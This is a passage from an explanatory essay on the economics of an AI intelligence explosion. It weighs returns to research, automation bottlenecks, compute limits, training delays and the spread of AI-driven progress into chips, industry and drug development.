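The same figures are much weaker evidence against the condition that r be above 1. If chips doubled in capacity about every two years, they doubled some 21 times between 1971 and 2014. The eighteen-fold rise in research effort amounts to only a little over four doublings. Dividing 21 by four gives an r of about 5, so chips, the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, easily meet the condition for acceleration. Chip capacity did not grow explosively because people were still needed to design each new generation. The comparison with AI software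 is loose, since Bloom and colleagues measure effort in money, which pays for equipment as well as labour, and the returns to labour alone would be lower. Still, a large fall in research productivity is compatible with strong feedback.

In the discussion under Harris's summary, a commenter who defends the paper accepts that diminishing returns are not decisive. The commenter treats them as one of five reasons for doubt and says that people who predict a singularity need an argument strong enough to overcome all five. That is reasonable to ask of someone who is confident that an explosion will happen, but it is less effective against someone who claims only that there is a substantial chance of one.

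Thorstad has further doubts about intelligence as a measure. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent, and he thinks they plainly have not. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

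As with Elo ratings, whether such gains count as linear depends on the scale, and the lack of an agreed scale is a problem for both sides. Estimates of r avoid it by measuring efficiency, but Ho and Whitfill concede that most people don't mean more numerous AIs when they talk about an intelligence explosion. An unlimited supply of copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would change very little. Converting efficiency into intelligence requires an assumption about how many less capable researchers a more capable one is worth, and nobody has measured this. Gains in intelligence could make the feedback stronger than the estimates imply if great talent is worth far more than numbers, or weaker if intelligence improves much more slowly than efficiency.

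Thorstad also questions the step from intelligence to design ability. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by observing that Turing was only somewhat better at design than the average person, yet he could design a computer when most people could design almost nothing important. Thorstad replies that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and did not design the first computer. He also argues that a single case shows, at most, that the thesis held at one point in history, while a singularity requires it to hold at every level of intelligence up to superintelligence.

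The estimates of r describe past research, and r could fall as AI improves. Tadepalli notes that AI researchers have already used up some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually drop below 1, because computation has physical limits. They also suspect that existing estimates are too high for a world of fixed compute, since some recent software gains helped only because training runs were also growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

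The effect of a decline depends on its speed. If β starts at 1.01 in Chan and colleagues' calculation and rises by 0.1 with every doubling of A, the growth rate peaks at just under twice its starting value after about a year, then falls. If β rises by only 0.01 per doubling, the growth rate still reaches ten times its starting value, but after about ten doublings instead of eight and a half. The available data are too coarse to tell these two cases apart.

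### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky set out the pessimistic case himself in 2013, as one of three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", useful results rise only with the logarithm of effort. If 1,000 units of effort produce an improvement of 3 (the base-ten logarithm of 1,000), adding those 3 units to the effort raises the improvement to only 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing. Millions of copies of John von Neumann would then achieve little more than one, and it would not be worth paying to run them.

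In an "intelligence combustion", AI research behaves like the world economy, which has long reinvested its discoveries and grown roughly exponentially. Each AI system contributes only a small part of all progress, and growth speeds up gradually as machines take over more of the work. Yudkowsky tentatively attributes this view to Hanson.

The third possibility is the explosion. Yudkowsky defends it by arguing that although agriculture, science and computers all made people more productive, nobody could use those gains to get a larger brain, faster neurons or better basic ways of thinking. The returns that economists observe therefore come from a process in which researchers' intelligence stays nearly fixed. An AI system could use its gains to improve its own intelligence, so he expects its growth curve to be much steeper than the human one.

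Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue that greater intelligence need not become prohibitively hard to reach. If each gain in intelligence required exponentially more effort than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* might have taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. It is fair evidence against a steep rise in difficulty just below the human level, but provides little evidence about the difficulty above it. Evolution also had no designer who became more capable along the way, so its record is evidence about β but not λ.

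A commenter under Harris's summary tries to fill that gap. Humans can do science almost by accident, because abilities that evolved for simple tools and social life turned out to be useful for it. People are therefore probably close to the least intelligent creatures that could design something smarter than themselves, and it would be a coincidence if the easy improvements ran out right at the human level. They did not run out there in chess and Go. But both games have fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result. Much of AI research has no test of success that is as quick and certain.

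Yudkowsky's figures for the first nuclear reactor illustrate how much the generation time affects the speed of growth. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for the physicist Enrico Fermi to shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came from atoms that took time to break down. Without those delayed neutrons, but with the same multiplication factor, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

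## Bottlenecks and partial automation

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion within months usually start from the point where machines can do all of AI research. Until then, the work left to people is a bottleneck, meaning a task or input that cannot be sped up and so limits the whole process. Its effect on progress depends mainly on how much of the work people still do.

### How much speed automation buys

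Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI takes over tasks that used to fill 50 of them. Even if the AI finishes those tasks instantly, the other 50 days remain, so the project goes twice as fast. If AI takes over 90 days of work, ten remain and the project goes ten times as fast. In general, if machines do a share s of the work in no time and nobody can skip the rest,

speed-up = 1/(1 − s)

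Machines that work m times as fast as people still need s/m of the original time, so

speed-up = 1/((1 − s) + s/m)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains from running on many processors at once.

| Share of work automated | Instant machines | Machines 100 times faster | Machines 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
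| 99% | 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 100% | no limit | 100 | 10 |

Crossing the takeover threshold therefore speeds up development only slightly. If machines did their share of the work instantly, raising that share from 49 to 51 per cent would increase the speed-up from 1.96 to 2.04 times, a gain of 4 per cent, while raising it from 98 to 99 per cent would double the speed-up from 50 to 100 times. In the example laboratory, where AI did 32 per cent of the hours, research could go at most about 1.5 times as fast. If AI did all the coding and experiments but people still chose every question, the limit would be 3.3 times.

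The pace of technological development can rise sharply only near full automation, and only if the machines are very fast. If they are ten times faster than people, automating the last tenth of the work less than doubles the pace.

Whether gradual automation ends in a sudden break also depends on how the machines' share of the work rises. Suppose instant machines take over another ten percentage points of the work every year. The pace has doubled after five years and is ten times the original after nine, and in the tenth year the limit disappears. If machines instead take over half of the remaining work each year, their share goes from 50 to 75 to 87.5 per cent, and the pace doubles every year but the limit never disappears.

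The formula assumes that people can move to whatever work remains. If the laboratory's programmers cannot help to choose research questions, automating their jobs leaves the people who choose them as busy as before, and the project may go no faster. The formula also omits the time people spend checking the machines' work. If people need one hour to check work that would have taken them ten, automating 90 per cent of a project with instant machines makes it only 5.3 times as fast, the same as using machines that are ten times faster than people and need no checking.

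### When tasks can substitute for one another

The formula also assumes that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, but researchers can often do more of one task and less of another. A team with unlimited programming help might test twenty ideas crudely instead of spending a month deciding which one to test. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, the proportions are fixed. When it is between zero and one, tasks are complements, and more of one can only partly make up for a shortage of another. When it is above one, tasks are substitutes, and enough of one can replace another entirely.

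Tadepalli derives the most that a fixed number of people can achieve when machines do a share s of the tasks and machine labour is unlimited. For σ below one, the maximum speed-up is

1/(1 − s)^(1/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0, this reduces to the simple formula. At σ = 0.5, the figures in the "instant machines" column are squared, so automating half the tasks allows a fourfold speed-up and automating 90 per cent allows a 100-fold one. Tadepalli prefers σ = 0.61, a value from an economic model by the research group Epoch AI. At that value, automating 90 per cent of tasks allows a speed-up of at most about 370-fold. The speed-up has no upper limit once σ reaches 1.

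However, no laboratory has unlimited machine labour. If its chips can do ten times as much work as its staff, the two together can do at most eleven times as much as the staff alone, no matter how many tasks AI can perform. Automating more tasks only divides the same chips among more tasks.

In Tadepalli's model, the limit rises as the human share of tasks shrinks, so progress can keep accelerating even if people always keep some tasks, provided their share shrinks fast enough. To estimate how fast it shrinks, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones, and that AI research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's 96 test tasks. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work. After excluding the progress that came from more compute, Tadepalli finds that each doubling of cumulative research effort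 cuts the human share to about two-fifths of what it was. Progress would keep accelerating if this doubled the limit, and it raises the limit elevenfold at σ = 0.61 and about 2.5-fold with fixed proportions.

This part of the condition for an explosion held in 85 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, so the tasks left to people seem to be a smaller obstacle than the slow growth of the automated workforce. But the result depends heavily on assuming that only length makes a task hard. Choosing a research direction has no fixed length and no quick test of success, and people might still do it long after AI can complete month-long programming projects.

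### Weak links in the economy

Economists have studied the same problem for the economy as a whole. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), treat AI as the latest stage of automation, which has gone on for at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny to the computer chip. In the United States, the growth rate and the share of income going to the owners of machines were both fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. This is puzzling, because in the simplest model of automation both rise as machines take over more tasks.

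Their explanation draws on the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries that become more productive quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Their products get cheaper, but people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price. Spending shifts to services that have hardly become more productive, and growth comes to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

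Aghion and his co-authors model bottlenecks by treating tasks as complements. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the economy grows exponentially at a steady rate. In their example, the owners of machines end up with about a third of all income. Workers earn the rest, even though they do a share of tasks that shrinks toward zero, because those tasks are essential and machines cannot do them. When machines automate research as well as production, the tasks they still cannot do can prevent explosive growth.

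Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links" because the scarcest task limits total output. They note that the earlier paper allowed for explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. They also calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines and workers had kept improving at their historical rates, 87 per cent of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

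Almost none of that growth came when a machine replaced a worker. Firms switch when the two cost the same, so the switch changes output very little. The gain comes afterwards, because machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. This is another reason to expect no visible break when the machines' share passes one half. The measurements are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks firms automated in each year, a step they describe as heroic.

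They then simulated two futures. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, and economic growth speeds up for at least fifty years but reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. In the second, AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast. Incomes then become infinite around 2060, but only when machines take over the last weak links.

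### A long wait or a sudden finish

Jones (2026) takes the gradualist view in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, arguing that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains come late. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In the essay's journal version, Jones adds that desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times as productive. He also warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner, because an attacker can do great harm by breaking a single link.

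Others accept the mechanism but expect the weak links to disappear sooner. The fastest of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios has growth of 13 per cent a year by 2040. In the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent by then, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously each side takes weak links.

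The model alone cannot settle this, since it allows both a long gradual period and an explosion at the end of it. Gradualists have good reason to say that impressive automation of most tasks need not change the growth rate much. But by the same calculation, stable growth so far gives little reassurance, because growth would look fairly stable even a few years before an explosion. The explosion also requires machines to take over the hardest tasks fairly quickly once they have taken over the others. If each remaining task takes longer to automate than the last, there may be no explosion.

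Weak links may matter less in AI research than in the whole economy. Chan and colleagues expect AI R&D to be one of the first fields that machines fully automate, since most of it happens on computers and many of its results are easy to measure. But they say nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

AI research could also speed up for a while and then stall. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate such "growth spurts" with two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half of the compute and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the whole becomes only about twice as efficient, as in the table. A spurt also ends when the improvable part reaches its own maximum. For example, code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity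 can only double in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model. A few months of rapid progress would therefore be weak evidence that an explosion had begun.

### Compute for experiments

Even if AI could do everything a human researcher does, it would still need compute to test its ideas. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between running automated researchers, running their experiments and training the next model. Tadepalli's model counts only the compute for running the researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its R&D compute in 2024 for experiments and other work outside the final training runs of its released models. The balance may be changing. OpenAI reported in July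 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Whether this limits an explosion depends on how far better thinking can replace experiments. Automated researchers might choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. They might also produce many promising ideas but have to wait for chips to test them. The elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose each accounts for half of research spending, and automation makes labour far more plentiful while compute stays fixed.

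| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.893 | 16 times | about 325 times |
| 2.58 | about 330 times | unlimited |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They looked at how the amount of compute the companies used per employee changed as the price of compute changed relative to wages from 2014 to 2024. If a company can easily replace staff with compute, it will buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper.

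Their estimate is 2.58 if the useful input is compute itself. This means that when compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, companies use about 2.6 per cent more of it per employee. Labour and compute would then be strong substitutes, and an explosion would be possible if the returns to research were high enough.

The result reverses if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. For this case, Whitfill and Wu count the number of experiments near frontier scale that a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. They then estimate an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are needed in fixed proportions, so extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

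The estimates differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, and companies used much more of it per person, which looks like substitution. But frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of one experiment at their scale rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on such experiments, which suggests they had no good alternative.

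Whitfill and Wu then work out what each case implies for an explosion after full automation:

- If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is the familiar one that the returns to research, r, exceed 1.
- If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research effort must exceed 1. When labour accounts for a third of the effort, r must be above 3.
- If it is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort. Progress can keep accelerating only if new ideas get easier to find so quickly that even a fixed number of human researchers would cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

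The third case rules out endless acceleration but not a large increase in speed. With an elasticity of 0.893, the ceiling in the table is so high that other limits would probably matter first. With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort could at most double. Knowing only that the elasticity is below 1 is therefore little help in estimating how fast progress could become.

The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that one news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The estimate of 90 per cent for experiments and other unreleased work suggests a very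 different ratio. Using a different constant ratio would not change the elasticity, but the elasticity would change if companies had shifted their compute between research and training over the years.

The more optimistic estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.893, below the dividing line, when they calculate the price of compute differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

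Much therefore depends on whether small experiments are good enough. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient, so automated researchers could run more and more of them on the same chips. They consider this a plausible but unproven way around the limit. It doesn't help in Whitfill and Wu's second version, where better algorithms increase the effective size of frontier models by the same proportion as they make experiments more efficient. The number of experiments that can be run at the new frontier therefore stays the same.

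Better extrapolation would help in either version. If researchers can predict how a technique will work at full scale from a test a thousandth of the size, they can run 1,000 tests with the compute of one full-scale experiment. If automated researchers learned to make the same predictions from tests half that size, they could run 2,000. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate some results from very small models, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. The best evidence would come from randomly assigning research teams different amounts of compute and labour and comparing their results. Cunningham and colleagues propose such an experiment but acknowledge that it would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, they suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the compute.

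### Waiting for training runs

Time can be a bottleneck even when compute is plentiful. Chan and colleagues note that training a frontier model can take three months or more. Suppose a company spends three months developing each model and three months training it. If automated researchers finish the development instantly, the company produces models only twice as fast.

The calculation in which software progress becomes ten times faster in 17 months leaves out this limit. Its nine doublings get steadily shorter, from four and a half months to about two weeks. If every doubling needed its own three-month training run, the last seven would take three months each. All nine would take about 29 months, and progress would never be more than one and a half times as fast as during the first doubling. This is a pessimistic case, since one training run can combine several improvements and some improvements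 need no new run.

Eth and Davidson treat months-long retraining as one of the two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, alongside limited compute for experiments. They expect both to slow progress but not necessarily to stop it from accelerating, because more efficient algorithms can shorten training as well as improve its results. Suppose each generation of AI makes training four times as efficient. Developers could keep a 90-day run and get four times as much out of it, or halve the run and still get twice as much. If they halved the run every time and research kept up, the runs would take 90, 45, 22.5 days and so on, totaling no more than 180 days.

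With shorter runs, each generation therefore improves less than it could have, but the generation time would be able to shrink, which Ord showed is necessary for singular growth. Present gains are much smaller than those in the example. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent, which would save about one day in a 90-day run.

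Another way to save time is to keep improving a model after its initial training instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues list this as a possible workaround, but say that nobody knows how far either method can go and that there is no direct evidence on how much training time would slow an explosion. The two methods make it hard to argue that retraining rules out acceleration, but they do not make it likely that model generations will shrink from months to days, since some training steps have to happen one after another.

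### Software and hardware together

Most of these limits are tightest when the stock of chips is fixed. If AI also speeds up the design and production of hardware, the compute available for experiments and training grows too. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek's *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026) models software, hardware and the rest of the economy as a network in which progress in each part helps the others. According to Chan and colleagues, its main finding is that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an intelligence explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

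A network can accelerate even when none of its parts could do so alone. Let S be the quality of software and H the quality of hardware, and suppose that

dS/dt = S^0.8 × H^0.3

dH/dt = H^0.8 × S^0.3

If hardware stands still, software has a growth exponent of 0.8 and grows more slowly than exponentially. The same is true of hardware if software stands still. But if both start at the same level, they rise together, and each grows with an exponent of 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, which is enough for singular growth. Davidson and his co-authors use a general test, which Cunningham and colleagues explain. The test is to put all the exponents in a matrix and calculate its largest eigenvalue, which measures the overall strength of the network's feedback. Progress accelerates if this eigenvalue is above 1, and in the example it is 1.1.

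In another feedback loop, more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for chips and data that make AI more capable. In principle, this loop could accelerate AI progress even without better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think it already operates within individual AI companies, though investors currently provide most of the money.

The finding weakens the claim that weak links must keep progress gradual until machines can do everything. But it only gives a condition, and checking whether the real economy meets it requires knowing how strongly each part of the network affects the others. Cunningham and colleagues find little direct evidence on some of these effects, including how much economic output rises as AI becomes more capable. An explosion that depended on hardware as well as software would also probably take longer to become visible, because developers can use a better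 algorithm almost immediately, whereas new hardware usually takes years to manufacture and install.

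## From automated AI research to the rest of technology

A software intelligence explosion would improve AI, but drugs, batteries and engines would not improve until somebody used the better AI to develop them. AI R&D could therefore reach the takeover threshold years before R&D as a whole does. The length of the gap depends on how much of other research consists of thinking, and on how long the rest of the work takes.

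### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that rapid progress in the rest of technology would soon follow automated AI research. They think AI that can replace human researchers would probably bring as much technological progress in less than ten years as the past century did in a hundred. By technological progress they mean scientific and other intellectual advances as well as new products. If the century after 1925 had gone ten times as fast, people would have landed on the Moon in 1929, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

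MacAskill and Moorhouse begin their argument with the supply of research labour. The effective number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year. Each year, a model of a given ability also gets about ten times cheaper to run, and the stock of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold, so AI companies can run 25 times as many copies. That is an increase of 2,400 per cent, or 600 times the human rate. They therefore say that AI research labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human research labour.

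The ratio of 600 is correct for growth over one year, but it depends on the period chosen. Over one month, the same trends give growth of 31 per cent for AI and 0.33 per cent for people, a ratio of 94. AI labour doubles every 2.6 months and human labour every 17.7 years, a ratio of 82, so the one-year figure makes the contrast look larger than the doubling times do.

The tenfold fall in running costs is also uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse base it partly on the price of a model as good as GPT-3.5, which fell from $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to about $0.04 less than three years later. They also assume that running costs halve whenever effective training compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) doubles. But in a footnote, they derive a weaker rule, in which running costs halve only when effective training compute quadruples. Under that rule, costs fall about 3.2-fold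 a year, close to Tadepalli's estimate, and AI labour grows about eightfold a year instead of 25-fold.

Even eightfold growth would be more than enough for their conclusion. They use the same equation that economists apply to software, with values from Bloom and colleagues for the whole economy: λ is 0.75 and β is 2.4. They measure technology by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The calculation has four steps:

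1. If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology improves by 4 × 0.75/2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year.
2. To make progress ten times as fast at once, research effort must jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
3. To hold that pace while ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow by 40 per cent a year, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade.
4. Altogether, research effort must rise about 620-fold in ten years.

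In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They calculate that this would bring more than 300 years of progress. They assume that training runs have stopped growing and that there is no software feedback loop, so the compressed century does not require an intelligence explosion.

It does require AI labour to keep growing for some other reason. With these values, the returns to research, r, are 0.75/2.4, or about 0.31, far below 1, the threshold at which automated research accelerates by itself. If the automated workforce stopped growing after full automation, technology would speed up once and then slow down again.

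### How far thinking can replace experiments

The 620-fold figure is based on the assumption that research consists only of thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse correct for this by weighting thinking at 70 per cent, roughly labour's share of R&D spending, and physical work and equipment at 30 per cent. If laboratories stay as they are, thinking must then increase about 7,400-fold. They allow for a 10,000-fold increase, which is only a thousandth of the increase in their conservative scenario.

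But their formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between thinking and physical work. If the elasticity is lower, existing laboratories cap research effort, just as fixed compute does in AI research. The table keeps their other values and shows the most that unlimited thinking could achieve with today's laboratories.

| Elasticity of substitution | Greatest speed-up | Progress in the first decade |
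|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 times | about 18 years |
| 0.7 | 8 times | about 41 years |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Progress over the decade is less than the speed-up suggests because ideas get harder to find. An elasticity of 0.7 is a published estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. The elasticity for science could well be different. Nobody knows it well, and a modest change in it is enough to reduce a century's worth of progress to four decades' worth.

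The economist Philip Trammell pointed out a related problem to MacAskill and Moorhouse. A growing population of AI researchers would first do the work that many can do at once, so the remaining work would increasingly consist of experiments that have to happen one after another. MacAskill and Moorhouse tried a version of the equation in which every tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount of speed. In that version, ten million times the effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas never get harder to find. They concede in a footnote that "the case no longer seems clear" on this version.

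They still think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not. They argue that overall progress is an average, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could make up for a lack of progress in particle physics. This argument works if progress means the number of discoveries, but it is weaker if progress means economic output, because fast-improving industries tend to shrink as a share of the economy. They also expect AI to get more out of each experiment, since a laboratory with abundant AI labour could put the equivalent of millions of years of human thought into planning one.

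Their best answer is that laboratory capacity could grow. People whose office work AI had taken over could run experiments, and robots could do so later. In the table, research effort can rise in proportion to the physical capacity for research, so its growth would depend on how fast machines could build more of that capacity.

### Explosions in software, chips and industry

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, distinguish three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

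- Software: AI improves the algorithms and data behind AI, using the chips that developers already have.
- Chip technology: AI designs better chips and better ways of making them, so the same number of factories produces more compute.
- Chip production: AI and robots build more chip factories, along with the power stations and equipment they need.

AI could drive an intelligence explosion by improving software alone, by improving both software and chip technology, or by also expanding chip production. A software explosion could take place inside a few data centres and leave other industries unchanged. If the explosion also depended on chip production, machines would already have to be mining, building and generating power on a large scale, so they would have taken over much of the rest of the economy.

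Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, extend the third loop to manufacturing, with robot factories that build more robot factories. They expect this to begin with AI directing human workers, for example by watching a task through a phone and giving advice. Workers might become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and people leaving office jobs might double the manual workforce. Together these gains would raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the human workers. Eventually very small machines might do the building, since smaller machines can copy themselves faster.

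The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that, with abundant AI labour but present physical technology, self-replicating robots could double in about a year. Experience in other industries suggests that the cost of making a robot would halve after every one to five doublings, and each halving would double the growth rate. If it takes three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the three after that nine months. The world would then have 512 times as many robots after five and a quarter years, instead of the nine years it would take at a constant pace. Fruit fly populations can double in days, which Davidson and Hadshar take as evidence that complex machines might eventually do the same.

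This loop is in one respect easier to sustain than the software loop, because twice as many robot factories can build twice as many new ones. Growth is therefore exponential even without new discoveries, and any improvement makes it faster. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill say the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

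But the loop would start later and run more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system at once but would need years to manufacture millions of robots. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robots perhaps every one to four years. Developers also have far less data on physical tasks than on office work.

All of this depends on robots that can do nearly any physical job. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a $100,000 robot working round the clock in place of someone earning $50,000 a year could pay for itself in under six months. This assumes that a robot at roughly today's price can do the whole job, but they compare the dexterity of current general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note. The feedback mechanism is sound, but the doubling times are little more than informed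 guesses.

### Speed limits outside the laboratory

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), separates four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use. Faster invention does little to speed up the economic transformation if the later stages stay slow.

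Safety slows those stages most where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. A more complex system, the health-software company Epic's tool for detecting sepsis, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which often means the doctor has already recognised the infection.

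Even harmless products spread slowly because people have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Electric power barely affected productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned the buildings and reorganised the work.

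The same limits affect how AI learns. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, since better driving allowed more driving and so produced more data. But this took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same obstacle in gaining new scientific knowledge wherever it requires experiments on people or organisations, from drug tests to economic policy.

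They doubt that recursive self-improvement will arrive at a single moment, since AI developers already rely heavily on AI and will probably rely on it even more. But their main argument, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, is that the limits would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because many of them lie outside the AI system.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse partly about what to measure. If AI designed a thousand useful alloys in a year and manufacturers adopted five, progress would be enormous measured by inventions but very small measured by products in use. But the two positions also conflict over how fast development can go, because turning an invention into working technology includes the trials and safety tests that Narayanan and Kapoor say set the pace.

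Critics dispute the inference that AI is a normal technology if its effects are slow. oliviahelens points out in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that change could be gradual at first and still differ in kind from anything before it. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that slow regulation would become very expensive if it held back explosive growth, and that a single country that waived its permits could soon have most of the world's industry. This argument is more convincing for factories than for medicines, since waiving a permit does not reveal whether a drug is safe.

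Some technologies can also do harm without anyone adopting them in the ordinary sense. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. The limits they describe therefore apply best to products that need willing customers and a regulator's approval.

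### A new drug, stage by stage

Drug development combines very fast and very slow kinds of work. The durations below are illustrative, but they put the stages in realistic proportion.

| Stage | Without AI | With AI | What sets the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 3 years | 0.1 years | Very little |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 2 years | 1 year | How long side effects take to appear in animals |
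| Human trials | 6 years | 4 years | Recruiting patients and following their health |
| Regulatory review | 1 year | 0.4 years | Checks, meetings and periods of public notice |
| Total | 12 years | 5.5 years | |

AI makes the design stage thirty times as fast but the whole process 2.2 times as fast. Instant design would save only another five weeks. Gains at the design stage can be large. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years to produce the protein structures that DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted in one year. A protein's structure helps chemists design a molecule, but it does not show what that molecule will do in a patient over two years.

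The number of new drugs can rise much faster than the speed of developing each one. Suppose that 10 of every 100 drugs entering human trials work, and that AI picks candidates so well that 50 do. The same number of trials would then produce five times as many successful drugs, and twice as many trials would produce ten times as many. Measured by new drugs per year, medicine would advance at the pace of a century in a decade, even though each drug still took five and a half years. The surge would arrive later, and MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise say that fixed delays of a few years would postpone the faster decade without cancelling it.

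This works only if researchers can develop the drugs side by side. If the design of each drug depends on what the previous one did in patients, progress is only 2.2 times as fast. AI also has to learn which candidates will succeed, and for many diseases the best data come from the trials themselves. Chan and colleagues make the same point about biology in general, where real-world feedback is slower, noisier and more expensive than in AI research.

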